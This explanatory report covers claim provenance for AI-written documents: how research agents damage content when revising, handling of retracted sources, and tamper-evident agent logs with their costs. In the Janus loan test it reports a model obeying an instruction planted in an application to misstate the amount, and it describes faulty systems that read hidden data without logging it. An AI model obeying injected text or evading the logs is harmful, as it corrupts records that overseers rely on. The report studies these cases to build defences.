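The original run found 11 retractions. Most disagreements were over whether a claim had been "weakened" or "retracted", in sentences such as one stating that a method "does not by itself guarantee" a result. The definitions make such disagreements likely, because a claim counts as retracted if the rewrite states that it holds only in a narrower form, which is very close to weakening it or narrowing its scope.

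People also find it difficult to judge whether an edit makes a claim stronger or weaker. *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing* (2014) describes an early attempt to label such edits between versions of scientific papers, in which annotators reached only "fair" agreement. An organisation can reasonably combine these two labels when it reports totals, but it should keep both wordings of each individual claim so that an auditor can decide.

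### Five research agents revising their own reports

Deep research agents have to revise much longer texts and keep the citations attached. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used MR DRE, a benchmark first published in January 2026 and updated in November, to test how well agents do this. Five agents wrote reports on 266 research questions. Each question had a list of criteria for a good report, averaging 13 to 26 items depending on the question set. A model judge scored each criterion as absent (0), partly covered (0.5) or fully covered (1).

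Each agent then revised its report after one of three kinds of feedback:

- *Content feedback* asked for something that the criteria required and the report lacked.
- *Format feedback* asked for a change in structure or style, such as a summary at the top.
- *Self-reflection* was a bare request: "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

Chen and colleagues measured the revisions with two rates:

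incorporation rate = requested criteria fully covered after the revision ÷ all requested criteria

break rate = covered criteria whose score fell ÷ criteria at least partly covered before the revision

For format feedback, the judge decided whether the agent had followed the request. Scoring is reversed for criteria that describe errors to avoid.

Suppose a report on Example Corp fully covers 12 criteria and the user asks for a missing section on debt. The new version adds the section but loses three of the original criteria. The incorporation rate is 100% and the break rate is 3/12, or 25%. The report now covers 10 criteria instead of 12.

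The table shows the results. Changes in support are in percentage points, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Agent | Feedback | Incorporation rate | Break rate | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | Content | 93.6% | 29.7% | −14.5 |
| | Format | 98.5% | 14.8% | −14.4 |
| | Self-reflection | – | 14.9% | −6.6 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Content | 92.6% | 34.3% | −19.5 |
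| | Format | 85.5% | 27.8% | −33.8 |
| | Self-reflection | – | 20.5% | −61.3 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | Content | 93.0% | 38.6% | −6.9 |
| | Format | 91.1% | 23.9% | −3.6 |
| | Self-reflection | – | 8.5% | −5.5 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | Content | 90.2% | 31.5% | No citations |
| | Format | 94.3% | 23.2% | No citations |
| | Self-reflection | – | 9.9% | No citations |
| DR Tulu | Content | 90.3% | 23.5% | −4.8 |
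| | Format | 94.9% | 14.0% | −2.3 |
| | Self-reflection | – | 11.4% | −4.1 |

The agents made over 90% of the requested edits in all but one case. But each agent also damaged between 16% and 28% of the content it had already covered, averaged over the three kinds of feedback. Even requests about format caused damage. When a user asked for more varied sentence lengths in a report on Palantir, the agent left out a whole paragraph.

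Chen and colleagues call the last measure "citation faithfulness", but they define it as the share of cited claims that the cited pages support. This share fell in 35 of 36 comparisons for the four agents that cite sources.

Perplexity's agent lost 56 to 67 points, depending on the questions, when asked only to reflect. The drop came mainly from the 68% of its revised reports that had no citations. If those reports scored zero, they account for about 50 points of the average drop. Their claims may have been as accurate as before, but readers could no longer trace them to their sources.

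The break rate is a fairly reliable measure of lost content. Two of the researchers checked 30 cases where the judge had found damage and agreed with about 96% of its scores, but they didn't check for damage the judge had missed. The rate also can't replace claim labels, because one criterion may cover several claims, and some could change without affecting the score.

### Later rounds and attempted fixes

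Further rounds of feedback undid some of the earlier corrections. For 75 of the questions, Chen and colleagues continued the revisions through a fourth version of each report. Perplexity's agent had made 90% of the requested changes in the second version, but the fourth contained only 66% of all the changes requested up to then. The earlier requests were still in the agent's input.

Chen and colleagues tried two fixes on two of the agents. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the user's feedback into a detailed edit plan with an instruction to change nothing else. In the other, a separate model with a search tool revised the report. The table gives the results for content feedback.

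| Agent | Method | Break rate | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | No fix | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| | Edit plan | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| | Separate reviser | 10.7% | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | No fix | 25.6% | −4.1 |
| | Edit plan | 14.1% | +1.3 |
| | Separate reviser | 9.5% | −8.4 |

Both fixes preserved much more of the content, but the separate reviser made the loss of support worse. With format feedback, neither fix reduced the break rate by more than 5 points. A system that checks only for preserved content could therefore miss a serious loss of support.

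The agents used models from 2025, so newer ones may do better. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran LangChain's agent on 50 research tasks with three models, including the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When DeepSeek revised its reports without guidance, it met 26% of the criteria it had previously failed and stopped meeting 16% of those it had met. The net gain was only one criterion across all 50 tasks, because it had met many more criteria than it had failed before revising.

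Feedback on gaps in the research helped much more, raising scores by 8 to 15 points in the first revision. A second revision raised only DeepSeek's score by more than 2 points, and GPT-4.1 lost 24% of the criteria it had met. Sabharwal and colleagues point out that the agent rewrites the whole report each time, so any claim can change.

### Restricting what an edit can change

Models also damage existing documents when asked to edit them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing tasks in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were few but severe, and nothing alerted the user to them.

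One way to limit this is to have the model submit specific edits instead of rewriting the document. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent reviews a company's filing and another revises it. The second agent submits each edit as three items: the exact text to find, its replacement, and the identifiers of the review comments that prompted it. Software makes the change only if the text to be replaced occurs exactly once in the current draft, ignoring differences in spacing. Otherwise, it rejects the edit and records the reason.

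These *anchored edits* leave everything outside the selected text unchanged. They also fill in part of the revision record automatically, since each edit includes the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. Only the claims in the edited passage and any claims that depend on them need new labels. For example, if an edit corrects Example Corp's revenue, the claim about its margin also needs a new label.

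Zhang and colleagues tested the whole system on 380 tasks based on past reviews by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A model judge found at least one harmful change in 5.8% of the tasks it audited, or 4.5% when the agents could learn from earlier cases. A harmful change adds an unsupported claim or a contradiction, or damages a supported statement. These rates aren't comparable with MR DRE's break rates, which count criteria within a report. Zhang and colleagues required the same kind of edits from every agent they compared, so the experiment doesn't show how much anchoring helped. They also didn't measure how often people agreed with the judge.

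Anchoring controls where an edit happens but not what it does to the claim. An agent can still select the sentence about the price increase and delete "probably". *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) proposes a "claim-preservation contract", a list of the claims that a revision may and may not make. In its example, a draft may say that exposure to a programme "is associated with" an outcome, but not that it "reduces" the outcome. Changing the contract requires reconsidering the evidence. The example is invented, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

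Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) propose *evidence-locked revision* in *Paper Pilot*. A revision can freely improve the wording, but any new number, comparison, citation or interpretation triggers another audit of the changed text. A revision fails if it removes a statement of uncertainty without approval or turns an assumption into a fact. Each claim's record includes its revision history, and a human author makes the final decision.

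So far, they have tested only a shortened version of the rules, written into a prompt. They gave two OpenAI models three invented paragraphs and asked for a version that was "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". Software counted a revision as drifted if it added an unsupported number or a promotional or comparative term, or if it contained fewer hedges than the original.

| Model | Revisions that drifted, ordinary prompt | Revisions that drifted, with the rules |
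|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

With the rules in place, the models added no promotional or comparative terms and removed 40 hedges instead of 151. Some of the remaining drift may be harmless, because counting hedges, like any text comparison, measures changes in wording, and a sentence that loses one of two hedges may still make the same claim. But the models turned some cautious statements into firmer ones despite the instruction, so Jha and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules with separate software. They haven't yet tested that software, or whether repeating the audit and requiring human approval would catch the remaining changes.

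## Withdrawing conclusions when a source is corrected or retracted

A claim can also become false without anyone editing the text. Suppose Example Corp restates its fourth-quarter revenue from $4.2 billion to $4.0 billion two months after the analyst approved the note. Some of the note's claims are now false. The analyst has to find them, including any that don't mention revenue, and keep the claims that are still true.

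### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle described a general method for this problem in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). The program stores each belief with one or more *justifications*, which are sets of other beliefs that together are enough to establish it. A belief stands as long as every belief in at least one of its justifications stands. When someone withdraws a premise, the program follows the links to everything that depends on it and withdraws only the beliefs that have no complete justification left.

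Beliefs that justify only each other don't count as supported. If a note took a figure from a news article, and the article took it from the note, neither has an independent source for the figure.

Doyle also allowed a justification to depend on the absence of a belief, so that new information could overturn an old conclusion. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026), a design for storing a company's claims, does not allow this. There, the claim that nobody has submitted a competing bid needs a source stating it. The restriction lets the software update every claim in a single pass, with the same result regardless of the order in which the evidence arrived. It also suits an audit, because "Example Corp has not restated its accounts" should have a dated source like any other claim.

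### Restating the revenue

In this example, the restatement lowers revenue and costs by the same amount, so revenue is now $4,015 million and net income is still $803 million. The note also includes the claim that Example Corp outsold a competitor, Sample Inc.

| Claim in the note | Recorded justifications | After the restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-quarter revenue was $4.2 billion | The revenue cell in the filing | Withdrawn; the amended filing supports $4.0 billion |
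| Net income was $0.8 billion | The net income cell in the filing | Stands |
| The net margin was 19% | The revenue claim and the net income claim together | Withdrawn; the new margin is 803 ÷ 4,015 = 20.0% |
| Example Corp outsold Sample Inc | Either the revenue claim and Sample Inc's filing together, or a trade association's survey | Stands, because the survey is enough |

Truth maintenance removes the 19% but doesn't produce the 20%. Software can calculate the new margin only because the record also holds the formula.

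Citations alone wouldn't be enough for this. A search for sentences that cite the filing would return the net income claim, which hasn't changed, and would miss the margin if the analyst calculated it and gave no citation. The last claim might cite the two filings and the survey, but the citations don't show whether it needs all three or whether the survey alone is enough. The record therefore has to link claims to each other as well as to sources, and to group the sources that are needed together.

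It also has to show whether the sources are independent. If the trade association compiled its survey from the companies' filings, the survey also depends on the withdrawn figure, and the last claim has to be checked again.

A system should keep withdrawn claims in its records, because "In February, Example Corp reported revenue of $4.2 billion" is still true after the company corrects the figure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory for AI agents that keeps replaced records to answer questions about the past and marks the claims those records supported as needing verification. In their tests, however, the system didn't have to find the links between records, because human-designed annotations supplied them.

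### Asking a model to think again

It would be much simpler to tell a model that a source has been withdrawn and ask it to reconsider. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest of their four tasks, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. For example, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The model answers "B". The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other cases, the candidate with priority does not have the highest score, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

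The other tasks involve tracking changing facts (bAbI) and drawing logical conclusions (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models. "Reasoning" means the model wrote a brief reason before its second answer.

| Task | First answer | Answer should stay | Answer should stay, with reasoning | Answer should change | Answer should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
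| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

When the models answered the simple task without reasoning, they were right more than half the time only in cases where the answer had to change. They tended to drop the conclusion along with its first justification, although the scores were still available to them. The two logic tasks show the same pattern, but bAbI shows the reverse when the models answered without reasoning.

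The averages combine very different results from individual models. In the runs used as a baseline for training, Qwen3-14B kept the correct candidate in 17% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B kept it in 91%.

The wording may have caused some of the errors. In some of the written reasoning, the model appears to have misread the withdrawal of a candidate's priority as the removal of that candidate. People might also suspect that their answer should change if someone withdrew a statement and immediately repeated the question. But a user who tells a model that a source is no longer valid creates much the same situation, and the model could then drop a claim that another source still supports.

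Instructions helped a little. Park and colleagues told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, which raised accuracy on answers that should stay by 8.6 percentage points on the simple task and 3.2 points on average. A general request to be accurate added 1.4 points. Training on examples worked far better, with average gains of 32 to 53 points when the test used the same kind of task. But models trained only on choosing candidates improved by 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks, and Llama got worse on two of them. They had probably learned more about the task than about withdrawing evidence in general.

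None of the ten models is close to the current best, so these rates shouldn't be applied to leading commercial systems.

### Calculating what a withdrawal affects

He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, take the decision away from the model that answers. Their system keeps a map of a conversation in which each record holds a claim, its standing and a list of the records that support it. To find what depends on a withdrawn record β, ordinary software builds up a set *X*:

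*X*₀ = every record that lists β as a support

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *X*ₖ, plus every record that lists a member of *X*ₖ as a support

The process stops when a step adds no new claims. If β is the revenue claim, *X*₀ contains the margin claim and the comparison with Sample Inc. If another claim is that the margin beat the industry average, *X*₁ adds it.

He and colleagues prove that the final set contains exactly the records with a chain of links to β, and that the claims outside the set keep their standing and don't conflict with each other. The search time grows at most in proportion to the number of records and links, and the search makes no calls to a model. In conversations of up to 2,000 turns, it took less than half a microsecond.

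The search relies on the map being correct and having a reverse index of its links. Keeping the map up to date efficiently also requires that the conversation has at most 12 participants, that the objections between claims never form a loop, and that the software can list all the possible situations the participants are considering.

This guarantee is weaker than Doyle's because each record has a single list of supports, and the system accepts a claim only if everything on the list stands. The comparison with Sample Inc would fail after the restatement, even though the survey also supports it. When a participant offers new evidence for an existing claim, the system adds it to the same list, so better-supported claims have more ways to fail. The paper's statement that the system "flags exactly the conclusions that lose support" is true only when no claim has an alternative justification. An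 organisation could avoid the problem by storing each justification as a separate record of the same claim. Otherwise, it should treat the results as a list of claims to recheck.

The guarantee also covers only the links in the map, which a language model has to create from the conversation. When the changes were explicit, in a set of logic puzzles with successive edits, GPT-4o recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that withdrew a relevant premise. Ordinary conversation was harder. Four models labelled what each speaker was doing, such as proposing or abandoning a hypothesis, in a scripted discussion between three engineers. Even with full definitions and the current state of the map, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled only 63% of the turns exactly right.

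Answers were more accurate with the map, but still unreliable. GPT-4o answered correctly after every one of seven successive edits in 16% of the puzzles when it read the full text, 24% when it retrieved statements by similarity, and 35% when it read the premises recorded in the map.

A model can often follow dependencies once someone has written them down. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o had to identify which steps would be affected by each of 64 hypothetical withdrawals from case files. It was exactly right on all 64 when given only the relevant chain of steps, and on 61 when given the whole file of about 51,000 tokens. These questions didn't require the model to decide whether other evidence could still support a conclusion, which was hard for the models in the study by Park and colleagues.

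### Recording dependencies while the model writes

In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) has the model record the justifications for each claim when it creates the claim. Claude Sonnet built a database of linked facts from 300 cancer abstracts, 61 of them from papers that journals later retracted. It extracted facts, decided which names referred to the same thing and summarized related facts. Software then derived further facts by fixed rules. With each item, the model supplied a "receipt" listing alternative sets of evidence, each of which the model claimed was enough on its own. Receipts have the same structure as Doyle's justifications, so software can process a retraction without calling the model again.

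Choudhary measured how often a search returned an item that the remaining evidence no longer supported, according to the audit described below. The retractions affected 32.2% of 300 test searches. Existing systems delete only the facts extracted directly from the retracted papers. Doing this lowered the rate only to 28.0%, because most of the problem was in derived facts and summaries. Following the receipts lowered it to 0.8%, and the searches still returned 99.9% of the items they should have.

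The receipts are the model's own account of its work, so Choudhary tested them by removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. After the retractions, the receipts for matching names agreed with this audit in 68% of cases. The receipts for summaries agreed in only a third of cases, and every error kept a summary that should have been removed. The one-third figure is imprecise because few summaries were affected. In ten further tests with randomly chosen papers, 41% of 109 summary receipts were wrong.

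This happened because each summary had one receipt for several sentences, so evidence for one sentence could keep the whole summary even if the others had lost their support. When the model wrote one receipt per sentence, the receipts matched the audit in every decided case after the retractions, and in 88% of cases in a second test that removed a type of relation from the data. This is some of the best evidence that each provenance record should cover a single claim. But with the new format, the model wrote 857 sentences averaging 7 words, compared with 181 averaging 16 words before, which may be less pleasant to read.

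Like other removal tests, the audit can't show whether a conclusion survived because of the remaining sources or because the model learned it in training. Choudhary proposes having people check the affected items, but hasn't yet done so.

Regenerating everything without the retracted papers isn't a good alternative, because an auditor comparing the old and new versions couldn't tell which changes the retractions had caused. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248. An agent that rewrote the whole note on Example Corp to correct one figure would create the same problem, since ordinary redrafting also changes claims.

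### Retractions that models don't know about

All of these methods require someone to find out that a source has changed, and a model's training is a poor way to do so. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention before or after their retraction. All the retractions occurred before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B described 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. All three were wrong about the same 125 papers.

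When a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, its detailed explanation was usually wrong. For example, Gemma 3 listed fabricated data among the reasons a journal had retracted a paper on superconductivity, but the official notice gave other reasons. Models wrongly identified other papers as retracted in only 28 of almost 49,000 usable answers about those papers' titles and abstracts.

The prompt told the models to answer "from its title and abstract", and they often replied that the text didn't mention a retraction. A different question might therefore have elicited more of what the models had learned about retractions. The models also had no web access, so the results don't apply to products that search the web.

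Searching doesn't guarantee a warning that a paper has been retracted. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. The questions covered the topic, the paper's content, and whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 papers. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't do so for any paper. In overviews of the topic, the tools presented between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning. Newer versions may do better.

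*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI-written research by the share of supporting citations that don't rely on retracted work without a warning. A report with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper without a warning, would score 0.95 even if its main conclusion depended entirely on that paper. The score would be more informative alongside a record of which conclusions depend on which sources.

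A claim from a retracted paper may still be true, since journals retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication as well as for bad data, and another paper may establish the same result. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a test in which ChatGPT judged claims from retracted papers to be at least partly true, or consistent with research, almost two-thirds of the time. Some of those answers may have been right. A retraction removes one justification for a claim, and the claim should be withdrawn only if no other justification remains.

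### Corrections that don't reach the copies

Wikipedia is a common source for both retrieval and training, and its editors often take years to deal with a retraction. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the revision histories of English Wikipedia. Editors added 51.5% of these before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. These problematic citations lasted a median of 3.68 years.

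Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or added a warning to the article's main text. They didn't count notices in the reference list, so some of the "uncorrected" citations did have a warning that a reader or a program could find. Editors were quicker to correct citations that a program called RetractionBot had flagged. The study can't prove that the flags caused this, but editors plausibly act sooner when something points them to the exact citation.

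Training data have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) found about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers, or roughly one in three, in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models. In 79% of 145 checked cases, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Gracia also searched a collection of European Union laws for passages that the EU had officially corrected. Of the 2,082 passages that the search could test, 95.5% still had the original error. In one French example, the uncorrected directive required employers to keep records for at least one year, while the corrected text requires two. A claim that the minimum is one year would pass a support check against the uncorrected directive, so the provenance record also needs to include the document's current status.

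An AI model did nearly all the reading and classification in this study, with little human review. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops tools for this kind of measurement. The study doesn't show that errors in these collections caused any model's wrong answers.

When a model has both the original and corrected versions of a source, dates and labels can greatly help it identify which one applies. Gracia tested this with five models and 59 legal passages, each in its original and corrected versions. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, these four chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases, and the smallest model in 65%. The labels nearly revealed the answer, but a provenance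 record can supply the same information.

Information about retractions is often already available. OpenAlex, a public index of research, correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted papers that Gracia looked up. A provenance system could regularly compare the identifiers in its source fields with such an index, find the claims that depend on newly retracted papers, and recheck only those. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that an agent that recorded the reasons for its decisions was nearly as safe as one that rechecked everything, with 37% fewer checks.

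Sources don't always state that earlier information has changed. *TRACE* (2026), a system for managing the shared memory of several agents, applies explicit withdrawals directly. When a later observation only implies that an earlier statement is out of date, one model step proposes possible conflicts and another checks them, and either step can miss a conflict. For example, a company's amended filing is an explicit correction, while a news report that it has sold a division may only imply that last quarter's revenue is a poor guide to the next quarter's.

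A claim from parametric memory has no source field to compare with the index. If the model learned Example Corp's revenue in training and the note gives no source, the system won't find that claim when the company restates its revenue, and someone has to search the text for the figure.

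## What it costs to keep and protect the log

Anyone who can edit a provenance record can also falsify it. After Example Corp restates its revenue, the analyst who approved the old figure might be tempted to change the entry to "approved, subject to confirmation". Nobody would notice the change in an ordinary log file. Cryptographic methods can detect such changes with little overhead, but they can't show that the original entry was true.

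### How an auditor can detect changes

In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The table shows a log with three entries. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model received the filing of 12 February | None | 7a3f |
| 2 | Draft 1 gives revenue of $4.2 billion, copied from the filing | 7a3f | c81e |
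| 3 | The analyst approved draft 1 | c81e | 05d2 |

The software computes each hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes the revenue in entry 2 to $4.0 billion, that entry's hash becomes, say, 9b40, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, c81e. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 1 also leaves a mismatch.

The last entry, the analyst's approval, has less protection because no later entry contains its hash. Someone who rewrites it can compute a new hash for it. Someone who controls the whole file can even change entry 1 and recompute all three hashes. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a logging library built on a hash chain and acknowledges this weakness. The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash where the log's owner can't change it.

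A *Merkle tree* produces one hash for a whole batch of entries. The software hashes the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash, the *root*, is left. With three entries, it can pair the last one with a copy of itself:

left = H(7a3f, c81e)

right = H(05d2, 05d2)

root = H(left, right)

Once the company publishes the root, any change to the three entries would produce a different root. The company can also prove that entry 2 belongs to the batch without showing anyone the other two. It gives the auditor entry 2, the hash 7a3f and the value "right", and the auditor recomputes the root from them. For a batch of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes.

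Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) tested these protections on a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. They tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two entries. In the table, a "fork" means the log's owner keeps two versions of the history, each internally consistent, and shows them to different people.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and published roots |
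|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed only changes to the final entry. Publishing the roots was the only protection that exposed a fork, because each version of a forked log is consistent by itself. These results follow from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. They depend on the auditor having an untouched copy of the hashes or roots to compare with the log.

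### What an intact log can't show

The three hashes above would still match if the model never received the filing or misread it. A similar problem occurred in a test of Janus (Arslan, 2026), which holds back an AI agent's action until a signed, hash-chained log contains the decision that permits it. One of the test's 50 invented loan applications asked for 40,000 euros but included an instruction to write the amount as 4,000. The model complied, and the log recorded 4,000 and passed every integrity check.

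In that run, a later step declined the loan because the applicant had given no purpose. When Arslan replaced that step with one that approved everything, Janus paid out 4,000 euros. In the same way, if an extractor drops "probably" from a claim before the software logs it, the chain will protect the wrong version.

A log can also be incomplete. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeLedger*, studied systems that try a small model first and call a larger one only when necessary. They built faulty versions that read information the system shouldn't have had yet, such as the correct answer, without logging the read. Checking the log for inconsistencies caught 99.8% of the faults that appeared in it but none of the unlogged reads.

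To catch hidden reads, Hu and colleagues reran each decision with the hidden information changed and everything else the same. If the decision changed, the software must have read the hidden information. This method caught 99.8% of the hidden reads. However, the researchers had planted most of the faults themselves, and they had to specify in advance which information to change, so the method could miss an influence that nobody thought to test.

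A claim record should store a hash of the exact wording that the analyst approved, as well as the analyst's name, so that the approval doesn't carry over to later edits. Arslan discovered that an early version of Janus, which had passed all its own checks, could count a person's approval of a payment of 100 as approval of a payment of 1,000,000, because it tied the approval to the attempt and not to the amount. A claim record that names only the analyst has the same weakness.

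### The cost of recording

The table compares the measured costs of five systems. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents the only one not yet introduced, a system that signs each entry in an agent's long-term memory and records which earlier entries it came from.

| System | What it measures | Typical time | Storage | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Recording one event | 0.022 ms | Not reported | 22 seconds |
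| Agent Flight Recorder | Recording one event | 0.048 ms | 512 bytes | 48 seconds |
| MemLineage | Checking one entry | 0.082 ms | Not reported | 82 seconds |
| MemLineage | Writing one entry | 0.214 ms | Not reported | 3.6 minutes |
| CascadeLedger | Recording one request | 0.24 ms | 1,168 bytes | 4 minutes |
| CascadeLedger, with hashes | Recording one request | 0.41 ms | 1,542 bytes | 6.8 minutes |
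| Janus | Deciding on and recording one step before it takes effect | 5.39 to 13.46 ms | About 490 bytes per event | 1.5 to 3.7 hours |

These numbers come from different machines and tasks, so they give a rough idea of the overhead but don't show which system is best. Nakrani used one core of a server processor, Ouyang and Hou used a single unspecified core, and Bindschaedler and colleagues ran a Python prototype on an Apple computer. The prototype's 48 microseconds is the total time to record an event. Plain logging took 20 microseconds, so the protection added less than 30.

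Janus is slower because each step must wait for a decision. Most of that wait is spent reading the log, and the waits for different requests can overlap. The lower figure is for one step at a time with an empty log. With 256 steps running at once, the median rose to 66 milliseconds. Arslan ran these tests on a laptop with a virtual disk that may confirm a write before the data is safely stored, so a real deployment could be slower. In the loan test, Janus added about 0.14 to 0.16 seconds to a completed application, while the model's own calls typically took about 1.3 seconds.

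For a company handling a million requests a day, CascadeLedger's version with hashes would use about seven minutes of processing and 1.5 gigabytes of storage a day, or about 560 gigabytes a year. These figures exclude the text of the models' answers, and a provenance record also needs the source text. If each request retrieved ten passages of 2,000 characters, storing them all would add about 20 gigabytes a day. The company could store less by keeping one copy of each distinct passage and referring to it by its hash.

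Checking the log for tampering also takes little compute. Arslan verified 100 million events (46 GiB) in 254.5 seconds on one laptop. CascadeLedger averaged 4.3 events per request, so 100 million events would cover about 23 days at a million requests a day.

Publishing the roots can cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues put one root on a public blockchain for every 100 events. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. At 4.3 events per request, a million requests a day would cost about $99 a day on the low-cost network and nearly $300,000 on Ethereum. Batches of 1,000 events would cut these costs to a tenth, and at that volume a batch would still fill in about 20 seconds. The estimates assume particular network fees, which change constantly.

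Many companies don't need a blockchain, and may find a timestamping service or a public log run by a trusted operator cheaper and simpler. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party to trust.

### The cost of checking

Recording takes little computation because the software only saves what has already happened, but filling in the support field usually takes several calls to a model.

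*ProvenanceTrace* reports how long complete runs took. The finance runs produced an average of 27 claims and took 85 seconds, but most of that time went on coordinating the eight agents, which a company would need to do anyway. The Wikipedia runs produced only about four claims and took 161 seconds, mainly because of the checks. At 161 seconds each, a million requests a day would need about 1,860 runs in progress at all times.

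Running time doesn't translate directly into money, because it includes waiting and the developers don't report what they paid for computing. But even if checking took only 1% of the 161 seconds, it would take about 3,900 times as long as recording a request with hashes in CascadeLedger. Faster checkers, such as the one that replaced about 60 calls with a single pass, could narrow this gap considerably but not close it.

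Testing whether the model used its sources takes even more computation. Removing each of ten documents one at a time takes 11 model runs for one answer, including the original. Repeating each run five times to allow for random variation would take 55, and computing exact Shapley values would take 1,024. Running the simplest version on a million answers a day would add 10 million model runs. Running it on a random 1% of them would add 100,000, a 10% increase in the company's daily model runs.

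Some checks take little computation if the log contains the models' outputs. Hu and colleagues could rerun all the routing decisions for a request in about 5 milliseconds because they had saved the models' answers. Janus can also repeat its decisions without calling the model again. Saved outputs make it possible to recheck the fixed software around a model, but not the model's own choice of words.

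The largest cost may be the time people spend reviewing claims, which *ProvenanceTrace* doesn't measure. If an analyst needed one minute per claim, reviewing an average finance run would take 27 minutes. Reviewing only the claims the system marked as unsupported would take three or four minutes, but the analyst would miss any claim the system had wrongly accepted.

A sensible policy is to record everything and check selectively, because a company that saved the source text can check months later whether it supports a claim, but can't recover a search result it never logged.

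### Deleting personal data

An append-only log conflicts with the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people have their personal data deleted in some circumstances. Suppose the note on Example Corp quotes a former employee who later asks for their data to be deleted. Deleting the log entry that contains the quote would break the chain, and the auditor couldn't tell a lawful deletion from tampering.

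The usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the text, and the chain still verifies. AuditWeave allows this for source documents. But someone could recover a short or predictable item, such as a phone number, from its hash by trying every possibility. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the company deletes that value along with the text.

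Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the text of each event so that the company can make it unreadable by destroying the key. But their software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recreate an event key that the company has deleted. Deleting the batch key as well would not be enough, because it can be recreated from a master secret. Independent random keys would make it easier to delete a single event but would give the company many more keys to protect.

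Ouyang and Hou's system handles deletion by adding a signed marker that names the deleted entry and gives the reason. The log keeps a hash of the original entry's identifier and signature, so nobody can hide the deletion. This helps with audits, but the remaining data may not satisfy the law. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this depends on the country, how long the company keeps its records, and whether the remaining details could identify someone.

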